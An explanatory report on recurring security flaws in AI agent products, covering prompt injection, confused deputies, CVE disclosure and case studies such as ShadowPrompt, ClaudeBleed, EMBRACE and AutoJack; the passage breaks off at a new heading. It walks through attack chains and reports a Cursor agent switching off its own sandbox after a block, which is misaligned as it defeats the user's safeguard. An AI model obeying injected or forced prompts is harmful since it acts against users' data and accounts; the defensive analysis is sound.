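# Recurring families of security flaws in AI agent products

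## Agent products, their trust boundaries and how flaws become public

An agent product is a released system in which a language model reads outside content and acts through tools on a user's behalf. Examples include browser assistants that click through websites, coding agents that edit and run programs, office assistants with access to a company's email, and personal agents that manage someone's messages and files. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). It makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises the plan, repeating until it has finished or has to ask the user something.

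Researchers have published many security flaws in AI agent products, and the flaws tend to be similar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by a group from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, examines eleven real attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and classifies all eleven as failures to control where information flows. The products may share a design flaw, or the attacks may be similar only because attackers everywhere want other people's data. Deciding between these explanations takes some knowledge of how an agent product works inside.

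### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread mail" into an office assistant. The user interface is where the user types and reads. The model produces text, tools connect it to other systems such as the mailbox, and memory keeps notes between sessions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, to mean the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. The wider sense is more useful for security because many of the checks that could stop an attack belong in that ordinary software.

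A trust boundary is a point where content or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where the product ought to check them. The mail request reaches its first trust boundary when the interface passes the sentence to the harness, which has to establish that it came from the user. This is nearly automatic in the product's own window but takes more care in a browser, where web pages can also send messages.

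The harness then combines the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from memory and the user's sentence into one text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to call the mail tool, and the harness decides whether to run it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent touches protected resources such as files, commands, the network and stored state. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, they can let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic concedes that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts, which makes approval a weaker check than it looks.

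The mailbox returns a dozen messages, and the harness adds them to the context. Anyone who knows the user's address could have written one of them. Many of the security problems with agents start when strangers' text enters the same context as the user's request.

Two more boundaries come later and are easy to overlook. The first is crossed when the model saves a note, such as one that the user likes short summaries, which the harness will load into future sessions. If the note came from a message and not from the user, a stranger has gained lasting influence over how the assistant behaves. The second is crossed when the interface displays the summary. If the summary contains an image, the interface may fetch it from the server in the image's address, and data included in that address is sent out with the request. Displaying text can therefore open an outbound channel, which is any permitted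 route by which data can leave the product.

### Why the model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is text from an outside party that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. In the mail example, one message might contain a line telling the assistant to forward recent correspondence to an outside address, and a vulnerable model might comply. The sender needs no access to the product beyond the ability to email its user.

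Developers can tell a language model which parts of its input are instructions and which are only material to work on, but the model receives that guidance as more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model turns everything it receives into a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process requires the model to follow the user's tokens over a stranger's. Developers can mark off the untrusted part, train the model to give priority to its proper instructions, or run a detector over incoming content. Each of these makes a successful injection less likely, but none guarantees that the model will ignore a stranger's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly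 got past such markings and detectors.

A second difficulty, which better training would not remove, is that an agent often should follow instructions it finds while working. A user who asks a coding agent to set up a project expects it to read the project's set-up notes and follow them. A model that ignored every instruction in outside content would be safer but much less useful, so someone has to decide which of these instructions the agent should follow, and the user's request alone is seldom enough to decide this.

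The systems researchers conjecture that determined attackers will always evade defences inside the model, and David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Neither offers a proof. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors for them, but says its safeguards are no guarantee.

An older idea is a better guide to what to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission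 and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority for a party that lacks that authority. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its operators, and no way to specify which it was using at a given moment. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file and the operators give it another for the statistics file, so the compiler cannot mix them up.

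An assistant that reads mail is in the compiler's position because it holds the user's authority while processing text from strangers. According to David C, a programmer can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model, which is "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting what the deputy can do, and cites a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's content should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant reading mail from strangers could not forward or answer mail, which suggests why products seldom follow the rule strictly.

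### Origins, scripts, extensions and MCP

Agents that work in a browser depend on the browser's boundaries as well as their own. Browsers distinguish websites by origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host and port. A script from one origin normally cannot read pages from another, so a shop's website cannot read the bank page open in the next tab.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a web flaw that bypasses this protection by letting an outsider run a script as if it belonged to a trusted site. Typically, the site displays something a visitor submitted, such as a comment, without neutralising the code inside it. The browser cannot distinguish that code from the site's own scripts and gives it the same access.

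A browser extension is a small program that the user installs in the browser, often with powers no website has, such as reading and clicking in every tab. Web pages can send messages to an extension if its developer has put their site on a list of allowed senders. The browser reliably identifies the origin of the page that sent a message, but not whether the message came from the site's own code or from a script that an outsider injected into the page. An extension that acts on a message after checking only its origin is therefore no safer than the least secure page on that origin.

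The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools. Anthropic created it and has since donated it to the Linux Foundation. A tool provider runs an MCP server. The harness requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. These go into the context, and the model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions. Anthropic argues that an open protocol lets developers design security in once instead of patching each deployment, but products that share a protocol also share its weaknesses. One weakness is that tool descriptions are third-party text that the model has to rely on to use the tools.

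### What counts as a flaw

Offensive text, wrong dates and answers coaxed from a model that was trained to refuse them fall outside the subject unless something crosses a trust boundary. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what someone persuades a model to say or decide from what happens once the decision reaches the operating system. Pwn2Own, a competition that pays researchers to break into products, uses a similar distinction. For its category of coding agents, Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, rules out jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), any output that crosses no security boundary, and attacks that work only when the user has switched permission checks off.

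Vendors do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves out "content issues with model prompts and responses" and gives a separate address for jailbreaks, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's scheme also excludes jailbreaks. A company that pays for reports has its own reasons to keep the scope narrow, but the public catalogue of flaws, which pays nobody, has a comparable rule that behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

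Some cases that look like mere bad output do count as security flaws. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and an applicant who hides a line of text instructing it to approve the application. The system only produces a score, but an outsider has made the recruiter's decision.

### From a private report to a public record

Most disclosures begin with the finder privately sending the vendor a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company acknowledges a report within three business days and asks the finder to keep the flaw private until the two have coordinated the timing of publication. The vendor then fixes the product and may issue an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it.

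The advisory usually cites a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of individual flaws. More than 530 organisations can issue these numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Anthropic joined them on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give a vendor that can issue numbers the first chance to number a flaw in its own products. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, direct another body to issue the number.

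Each record also includes a type or cause, preferably from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue, and most include a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can reach the flaw with how much damage follows. Rashidi checked several records for coding agents against the US government's database. One of them, CVE-2025-59536 in Claude Code, is classified as CWE-94 (code injection) and has a score of 8.8.

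The type and severity labels are both less firm than they look. Prompt injection has its own type, CWE-1427, but according to the guidance attached to it, as reproduced by the incident response centre CIRCL, indirect injection may be a different weakness, misplaced trust in a source. Two people filing the same flaw could reasonably choose different types, so a search by type will miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the government database, used to score the severity of every entry itself. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 2026 the agency no longer routinely adds its own score where the issuing body has supplied one (NIST, 2026). For many products, the only published score now comes from the company responsible for the flaw.

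A flaw in a hosted service, which runs on the vendor's own servers, may never get a CVE. The vendor can fix it without asking customers to update anything, as it would have to if the flaw were in software on their machines. Microsoft acknowledged in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that cloud companies long took this as a reason to publish nothing. In the same post, it announced that it would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act, but it still decides whether to do so for less severe ones.

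The current rules encourage disclosure but do not require it. The issuing body may not refuse to number a flaw merely because the product is a cloud or AI service. It "should" disclose a flaw that could do significant harm or that needs action from others, but this is only a recommendation, and the vendor usually judges the harm. The rules also forbid numbering a flaw that nobody intends to make public. A vendor can therefore quietly fix a flaw in a hosted assistant without breaking any mandatory rule, leaving no public record unless the finder publishes. Installed tools and open-source projects are bound to look worse in the catalogue than hosted ones, regardless of which are safer, and this selective reporting complicates any count of flaws.

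### Flaw, family and structural cause

SQL injection is nearly thirty years old and well understood. It shows the difference between a single flaw, a family of flaws and a structural cause. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Many early websites built a query by joining their own command to the text a visitor typed into a box. If that text contained fragments of SQL, the database executed them.

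A single search box with this defect is one flaw, and the website's owner can fix it by filtering what the box accepts. A vulnerability family is a set of flaws in different releases or products that share a cause. For example, all the search boxes, login forms and order pages that join commands to visitors' text form one family. A leaked employee password that exposes the same customer records is not part of that family, because its cause is different. The structural cause of a family is the design property that produces its flaws and remains after any one of them is fixed. In this example, it is the practice of combining commands and data in one string.

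Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. He doubts that prompt injection will become rare in the same way, because a model has no separate channel for data.

The CVE catalogue records flaws one at a time and was never meant to identify families, but one of its rules comes close to a test for a structural cause. The rule applies when several products are vulnerable because they rely on the same specification. If the specification could have been used securely, each faulty product gets its own number. Otherwise the defect lies in the specification, and one number covers them all. For agent products, it is often hard to tell from outside whether a secure use was possible,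 and what happens after a repair is more practical evidence. A second flaw with the same cause in the same product a few weeks later suggests that the repair dealt with a symptom. A single recurrence is weak evidence, though, because the patch may just have been rushed. The same cause appearing in products from unrelated companies is much stronger evidence.

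## ShadowPrompt: a web scripting flaw that became a command to Claude

In March 2026 the security firm Koi, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome and named it ShadowPrompt. The extension, which had more than three million users, puts Claude in a sidebar, where it can open and read pages, click on things and run scripts for the user. Before Anthropic fixed the flaw in January, any website the user visited could send Claude a prompt that looked like the user's own, without the user seeing anything happen.

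### How the chain worked

The extension could receive messages from Anthropic's own website. One type of message carried a prompt, which the extension passed straight to Claude. Koi says Anthropic built this feature for the demonstration that introduces new users to the product. The list of permitted senders was too broad because it included every subdomain of claude.ai (every address ending in ".claude.ai") as well as claude.ai itself.

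One of those subdomains hosted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. An outside supplier, Arkose Labs, provided the puzzle, so Arkose's code ran at an Anthropic address. This would normally be a tolerable risk, because browsers treat each subdomain as a separate origin and an attacker who breaks into the puzzle page gains little beyond that page. The extension's list undid this separation by letting every subdomain send prompts.

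Koi researcher Oren Yomtov looked for a subdomain where an outsider could run a script. He found one because Arkose had left an old version of its puzzle online. The old version accepted messages from any website that embedded it, without checking the sender, and displayed text from those messages as web code instead of plain text. Together, these mistakes created an XSS flaw that the current version lacked. An attacker's site could load the old puzzle in an invisible frame, run a script inside it, and use that script to send Claude a prompt.

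The browser worked correctly throughout. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* (Yashar and Shelev, 2026) shows that Chromium, the engine under Chrome, looks up the sender's origin itself and ignores anything the page reports. In ShadowPrompt, the message did come from a claude.ai subdomain.

Each company relied on an assumption that was usually true. Arkose's developers wrote the old puzzle as though only a customer's page would send it text. Anthropic's developers wrote the list as though Anthropic controlled every script on every claude.ai address, which stopped being true once a supplier's code ran on one of them. Whoever gave Arkose the subdomain presumably thought of it as a place for puzzles and had no reason to know that a browser extension would accept commands from it.

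The attack needed both flaws. If the extension's list of allowed addresses had been stricter, a script inside the puzzle could have tampered with the puzzle but not reached Claude. Without the XSS flaw, an outsider would have had no way to send a prompt from any address on the list, even though the list was too broad. A reviewer who looked at only one of the two products could easily have rated its flaw as minor.

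### What the assistant's powers added

The browser's separation of origins, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, would ordinarily have confined a script on Arkose's page to its own origin. But the Claude extension is exempt from that limit and works across the user's tabs with the user's logins. A script that could give Claude orders could therefore use access that no website has.

Koi demonstrated the attack by having a malicious site steal a lasting access token, a kind of reusable pass, for the victim's Gmail, Drive and Contacts. Koi says an attacker could also read files in Google Drive, export the user's conversations with the assistant and send email as the user. Koi has a commercial interest in its claim that an attacker could do "practically anything", but the token theft alone is serious. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News, which covered the disclosure, reports anyone using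 the flaw against real users.

The extension was a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, since it carried out a stranger's request with the user's authority. It was also unusually convenient for an attacker, who could describe a task and let the agent work out where to click, rather than write code suited to the site under attack, as an ordinary XSS exploit requires.

Training the model to resist prompt injection would have helped less here than in the mail assistant example, because the harness presented the attacker's text to the model as a request typed by the user. Claude might still have refused a request that looked alarming in itself. But people do ask their assistants to read their mail and open their files, and an attacker's request for the same thing may look no different.

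### Two repairs, five weeks apart

Koi reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025 (27 December, according to The Hacker News), and Anthropic confirmed it the day after Koi's date. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of the extension, which The Hacker News identifies as 1.0.41. It accepted messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai, which excluded Arkose's subdomain and every other subdomain. The XSS flaw was still there, but it could no longer be used to reach Claude through the new version. Koi tested the fix on 18 January and found that its attack no longer worked.

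Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because users of older versions of the extension remained exposed while the old puzzle stayed online. Koi reported the XSS flaw to Arkose on 3 February. Arkose confirmed it within a day and blocked access to the vulnerable page on 19 February, which removed the known route to Claude in every version of the extension. But the block could not change the list inside the old versions, so a new XSS flaw on any claude.ai subdomain would have exposed their users again.

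Koi praises Anthropic's security team for its speed, and twenty days for the main repair is respectable. Removing the whole chain took 55 days, partly because, according to Koi's timeline, nobody told Arkose about the problem for the first 39. When a chain runs through two companies, someone has to notice that both need to make repairs. The timeline is Koi's own, and neither Koi nor The Hacker News cites a CVE number or an Anthropic advisory that could be used to check it.

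After both repairs, the extension still accepted prompts based on the address they came from. The list of allowed addresses was as short as it could be, but a script running on claude.ai would still have passed the check. Researchers soon found further flaws in the same extension.

### Earlier cases in Comet and Atlas

In an XSS-to-injection chain, an attacker uses a web scripting flaw (XSS) to deliver instructions to an agent. A case counts only if the flaw is on a site the product trusts and the product passes commands from that site to its agent. This definition excludes cases where a malicious web page takes control of an assistant by other means.

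The web half of the chain is older than AI agents. ndevtk (2023), an independent researcher, found that a Google extension for opening Drive files accepted messages from every google.com subdomain. An attacker with an XSS flaw on any of them could make the extension run a program on the user's computer. Google fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $3,133.70. The extension had no language model, but Anthropic later made the same mistake in its own list of allowed senders.

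The first clear case of the full chain involves Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. In *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*, Pedhapati and sudi describe noticing that Comet's assistant extension accepted messages from any perplexity.ai subdomain. They guessed that an XSS flaw on any one of those subdomains would let an attacker take over the browser. To look for one, they ran the tools of their employer, Hacktron, which sells automated security reviews. Before the tools had finished, sudi found a flaw by hand on the logout page of a site for a Perplexity fellowship. A filter in front of the site blocked their first attempts to exploit the flaw, but a colleague found a way past the filter.

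From that page, the researchers could reach Comet's assistant in two ways. They could call its tools directly, for example to open the user's Gmail in a tab and read it, without involving a model. They could also start the agent on a task of their choosing, which it carried out by clicking through websites. Strictly, only the second route is an XSS-to-injection chain, but both depended on the same list of permitted senders. In their demonstration, the researchers read a Gmail inbox and changed the user's Perplexity username. They failed to take control of the whole computer, and their attempt to install a malicious extension failed because the agent could not click the confirmation window. Perplexity released a fix within 24 hours and paid them $6,000.

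The same two researchers next examined Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The official record, which Spain's cybersecurity institute reproduces as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026), attributes the flaw to two conditions. Atlas made privileged browser functions available to every openai.com subdomain, and OpenAI's public forum, on one of those subdomains, had an XSS flaw. The Atlas flaw has the same cause as the ShadowPrompt chain, including the overlong list of trusted sites, but it did not involve prompt injection because the attacker's commands went to the browser and never reached a language model.

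Hacktron calls the Atlas flaw critical, while the CVE record rates its severity as medium. According to Pedhapati and sudi in *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, an attacker could control tabs, watch the user's browsing live and capture the login tokens that websites pass to one another, which would make it trivial to take over accounts on services such as Facebook or GitHub. The CVE description mentions browsing history and the opening and closing of tabs, but not login tokens. Someone relying only on the CVE record would think the flaw much less serious, and would have learned of it at least five months after Hacktron published on 2 December 2025.

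OpenAI's fix was less strict than Anthropic's. It moved the privileged functions from openai.com subdomains to chatgpt.com subdomains, which separated them from the forum but still left a whole group of subdomains trusted. Whether that is a problem depends on what OpenAI hosts on those subdomains, now and in the future.

Three unrelated companies had trusted every subdomain of a site, and in each case one neglected page (an old puzzle, a logout page, a forum) let an outsider in. Hacktron's accounts of Comet and Atlas were both public more than three weeks before Koi wrote to Anthropic. The same pair found two of the three flaws, so the discoveries are weak evidence of how common the flaw is. They are better evidence that it comes from a shared way of building these products. Comet and Atlas both keep part of the assistant on the company's website and part in the browser, and the website needs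 a way to send the browser commands.

Yashar and Shelev, who work for the security company Varonis, compared four browsers and found that this arrangement is avoidable. Brave loads the interface of its assistant, Leo, from files inside the browser, so an XSS flaw on a Brave website would not reach it. This was an easy choice for Brave, because Leo mostly summarises and answers questions and does not operate the browser. Microsoft's Edge keeps its assistant on a website but accepts commands from only one exact address, as Anthropic's extension now does. The researchers found that scripts running at that address could still reach browser functions that the assistant's own chat window does not use, so limiting which addresses can send commands does not make up for exposing powerful functions to them.

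The security company SquareX argued that an attacker who compromised perplexity.ai or Comet's extensions could run commands on the user's computer, and it named XSS as one possible way in. For its demonstration, SecurityWeek reported, SquareX installed a fake extension instead. This showed what an attacker could do from a trusted position, but SquareX did not show a scripting flaw that would give an attacker that position, so its warning does not belong with these cases.

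### EMBRACE: five tools with different faults

On 29 October 2026 the company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. It named the pattern EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) summarises researcher Gal Weizman's argument that vendors relaxed the rules of ordinary browsers so that their agents could preview projects and read open tabs. These rules stop web pages from running commands on the computer, stop local files from reading other files, and keep the address bar under the browser's control. According to Weizman, one of them failed in each tool. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that its report is partly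 advertising, but considers the technical details well documented.

The closest parallel to ShadowPrompt is a flaw in Cursor. Cursor's built-in browser let any web page put content directly into the box where the user writes to the agent. A malicious page could hide instructions there, and the agent turned them into an installation command, which the developer approved by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, initially blocked the installation. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page had not told it to. Whether the attack worked depended on the developer's choice of model. Forever Security reported the flaw on 10 September, and Cursor fixed it on 1 October without publishing an advisory or replying to the researchers.

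Cursor accepted prompts from all addresses, so an attacker did not need an XSS-to-injection chain. Anthropic's extension accepted them from too many addresses, but an attacker still had to break into one of them. In both products, a stranger's text arrived where the user's own requests belong. However, a search for scripting flaws on trusted sites would not have found Cursor's flaw.

The remaining four flaws are less like ShadowPrompt. In Copilot's preview browser, a page could report a false address, which then appeared in the address bar and also went to the agent. This would help anyone building a fake login page, but it does not carry commands. GitHub fixed the flaw on 13 October, before the researchers reported it. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local web page could read files elsewhere on the developer's computer and send them out. The attacker got in through a project that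 the developer had downloaded, and there was again no trusted website to break into.

Microsoft declined the file-reading report because VS Code asks developers whether they trust a project folder before working in it. Weizman replied that an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic rejected Forever Security's report of 23 July, then accepted one from Noma Security that arrived a day later. According to Cornelißen, both reports described the same problem. OpenAI did not answer the researchers but told The Register that it knew of the issue and was working on it. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October, and neither Anthropic nor the researchers have said whether Claude Desktop has one.

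EMBRACE is a good name for a place where flaws occur, and Weizman has a case that all five flaws stem from relaxed browser rules. But the flaws differ, and so do their fixes. A week later, he published a flaw more similar to ShadowPrompt. *ThisBash Escape* reports that a malicious browser extension able to control the claude.ai page could use a feature called Dispatch to make Claude Desktop run code, even on another computer signed into the same account. This attack also needs no XSS. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch.

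### AutoJack: a local service and a browsing agent

In June, Microsoft (2026) published AutoJack, a flaw it had found in AutoGen Studio, its open-source tool for building and trying out groups of agents. A development version ran a service on the developer's computer that started MCP servers on request. If an agent on the same computer opened a malicious web page, the page could use this service to run any program under the developer's account. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent that summarises web pages opened a malicious page, which then launched the computer's calculator.

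Three weaknesses made this possible. First, the service trusted any connection from localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. Second, it required no login. The software's general login check skipped this part because the service was supposed to do its own check, but nobody had written one. Third, the service ran whatever command the request contained, with no list of permitted programs.

Microsoft says the localhost check failed because an agent's browser runs on the developer's machine, so the pages it loads count as local. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because an ordinary browser tab also runs on the developer's machine. Browsers label a connection with the site whose page opened it, and Microsoft says this label would protect a developer who opened the malicious page in an ordinary tab. Microsoft reports that the attack worked, but does not explain why the agent's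 browser would label the connection differently.

Microsoft describes the agent in AutoJack as a confused deputy, which is fair, but the attack only resembles the ShadowPrompt chain. The malicious page ran its own script, so it did not need a flaw in another site. Once the agent had opened the page, the script sent its command directly to the local service without having to persuade a model. In both attacks, the software checked where a request came from instead of who had sent it.

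Microsoft says the affected service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, so only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source code during a limited period were at risk. The maintainers put the service back behind the login check and stopped it from accepting commands contained in the connection address. These changes required the sender to prove more than an address, whereas Anthropic had repaired its extension by shortening the list of trusted addresses.

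## Claude in Chrome after the first repair: trusting the site instead of the sender

Koi had found that the Claude extension accepted prompts from every claude.ai subdomain. Anthropic's January repair stopped ShadowPrompt by making the extension accept prompts only from claude.ai itself. The extension still treated anything from claude.ai as coming from the user or Anthropic, although other browser extensions can also run scripts on that site. Between May and September 2026, three security companies showed that such a script could make Claude start tasks the user had not requested. Anthropic's repairs during those months limited what a script could request, but the extension still did not verify the sender.

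### ClaudeBleed

Many extensions change the pages a user visits, as an ad blocker does when it removes ads. Chrome lets extensions place scripts in a page, and such a script can run as though it were part of the site. Any message it sends then carries the site's origin.

LayerX, which sells browser security, built an extension that ran a script on claude.ai and sent prompts from there to Anthropic's extension. The prompts passed the origin check because they came from claude.ai, and Claude carried them out. Anthropic's extension could not distinguish a script written by Anthropic from one that LayerX had added. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026 and published it in May under the name ClaudeBleed.

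An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. LayerX stresses that this extension would need no special permissions, which is slightly misleading because it must be able to run on claude.ai. The Hacker News describes that as permission to read or change data on the site. That is still a small permission compared with what LayerX did with it. In the company's demonstrations, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and took source code from a private GitHub repository. It also emailed a summary of the user's last five messages to an outside address, then deleted the sent copy.

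The extension was supposed to ask the user for approval before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email. LayerX's script gave the approval itself, because the extension did not tie approvals to particular actions. Claude consistently refused some requests, including one to share an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX got past that refusal by changing the text on the page so that Claude mistook sharing a file for something harmless. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’* quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who considered this deception more sophisticated than the prompt that began the attack.

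### Overbroad origin trust

ClaudeBleed is a case of overbroad origin trust, which means accepting a command because of the site it came from, without checking who sent it. Shortening the list of trusted sites does not fix this, because several parties can run scripts on the same site. On claude.ai, they include Anthropic, any supplier whose code Anthropic loads into the page, and the maker of every extension the user has allowed to change the page. The browser can confirm that a message came from claude.ai, but not that the user wanted it sent.

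An XSS attack exploits a flaw in the trusted site, so the site's owner can stop the attack by fixing the site. ClaudeBleed required no such flaw in Claude.ai, because the browser let an installed extension do what extensions normally do. ShadowPrompt had combined an XSS flaw with overly broad trust in origins, and the two companies' repairs fully removed only the XSS flaw.

ClaudeBleed also differs from prompt injection, in which the model mistakes outside content for an instruction. In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated prompt injection attacks on Claude in Chrome and four other browser agents at the Black Hat conference. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack. ClaudeBleed did not depend on the model making this mistake, because the extension passed it the stranger's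 text as the user's own request.

LayerX nevertheless calls its attack prompt injection, as does SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover*. The term fits the effect but suggests the wrong fix, because a model that ignored every instruction in every email would still have carried out LayerX's prompts. Weizman, the Forever Security researcher who found the EMBRACE flaws, uses "prompt forcing" for attacks in which someone controls the user's channel to the agent. Such an attacker can read the agent's replies and answer its objections. When Weizman had Claude Desktop install an unfamiliar package, Claude hesitated at first, then went ahead after it received further reassuring messages that appeared to come from the user.

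Cross-site request forgery, an older web flaw, is a closer match. In this attack, a malicious website causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site, such as a bank, where the visitor is logged in. Because the login is valid, the bank carries out the request. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security consultancy Trail of Bits compares the results of its attacks on several browser agents to both this flaw and XSS, and explains them by the browsers' failure to isolate their agents enough. Web developers learned long ago that a login shows whose browser sent a request but not whether the person meant to send it. The Claude extension's check had the same weakness, since an origin shows which site a request came from but not who sent it.

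### Two repairs in May

Anthropic answered LayerX within a day. It said that someone else had already reported the flaw, and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received the prompts. Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May. According to LayerX, this version still contained that code, but Claude now needed the user's approval before navigating, interacting with a page or summarising its content.

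The new approval request appeared in Claude's side panel, which scripts on web pages cannot reach, so LayerX could no longer supply the confirmation from claude.ai. But the original attack still worked when the user had turned on "Act without asking", a setting for people who don't want to approve each step. LayerX also found a way to start a session that skipped the approvals even under the default setting, "Ask before acting". Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked about the research and the repair.

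By version 1.0.72, later the same month, Anthropic had also restricted what a web page could ask Claude to do. The Hacker News reports that a page could no longer send its own text to Claude and could only choose from nine tasks stored in the extension. Three were practice exercises for new users, three operated the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three dealt with the user's Gmail, most recent Google document and calendar. This left attackers with far fewer options than ClaudeBleed, which had let them request anything.

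### The unverified click

On 21 May Manifold Security reported that another extension could start any of the nine tasks if it could run on claude.ai. The Claude extension started a task when it detected a click on a claude.ai page, and it treated the click as the user's choice. It did not check whether a person or a script had made the click, although browsers supply that information.

By default, the side panel opened with the task loaded and waited for the user's approval, but with "Act without asking" on, Claude started immediately. Manifold got the same result with three of Anthropic's models, Opus, Sonnet and Fable, as expected when the fault is in the harness. The prompt came from Anthropic's own list, so the attacker wrote none of it. Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but that term fits poorly because no outside text reaches the model.

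Manifold, which found the flaw, rated its severity at 7.7 out of 10 ("high") with the default setting and 9.6 ("critical") with automatic action. The Hacker News found no CVE number for the flaw as of 14 July, so there was no official score to compare with Manifold's.

The higher score is hard to assess. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, one task has Claude search the user's Gmail for promotional messages and click their unsubscribe links, and another changes sales records in Salesforce. A stranger should not be able to start either. But neither TechRadar nor The Hacker News explains how the attacker would obtain what Claude read, and LayerX had earlier found that its script could not see into the side panel. The published evidence is clearer for unwanted actions in the user's accounts than for theft.

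Manifold's second finding was that the side panel could start in the mode that skips approvals if the request to open it specified that mode. The warning banner appeared only once the session was running. Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to make such a request, but warned that a future flaw might allow it. LayerX had started such a session in version 1.0.70, so Anthropic had probably closed that route by then.

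Anthropic acknowledged both reports on 22 May and then closed them. It said that the problem behind the click was already covered by the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second finding as informational, because only the extension requested the mode without approvals, and only for tasks that the user had already told it to run unattended. This is defensible for a weakness that no outsider could reach.

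The handling of the first report is harder to defend. Anthropic marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, yet on 7 July Manifold found the code for both findings unchanged in version 1.0.80. The Hacker News unpacked that version and also found both weaknesses in its code. Manifold says that one more line of code would make the extension reject simulated clicks. The Hacker News points out that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether "resolved" meant that the company still planned a repair or that it had decided to accept the remaining risk.

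Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes the list of tasks as a repair that changed which requests someone could make without changing who could make them. The two earlier repairs had a similar limitation.

| Repair | Question it narrowed | Rule after the repair | Question it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0.41, 15 January | Which site may send a prompt? | Only claude.ai, without its subdomains | Who is sending from claude.ai? |
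| Version 1.0.70, 6 May | Which actions need approval? | Actions such as navigating or using a page, approved in the side panel | Who is asking when approvals are off? |
| By version 1.0.72, 21 May | Which task may a page start? | One of nine fixed tasks | Who made the click that starts it? |

Each repair reduced what an attacker could do. The channel was originally open to any website, but after the repairs an attacker could only start a short list of tasks, and only from another extension. The last column hardly changes, though, which is one reason to look for an underlying cause of the individual flaws.

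### BragJack: the same trust in five browser agents

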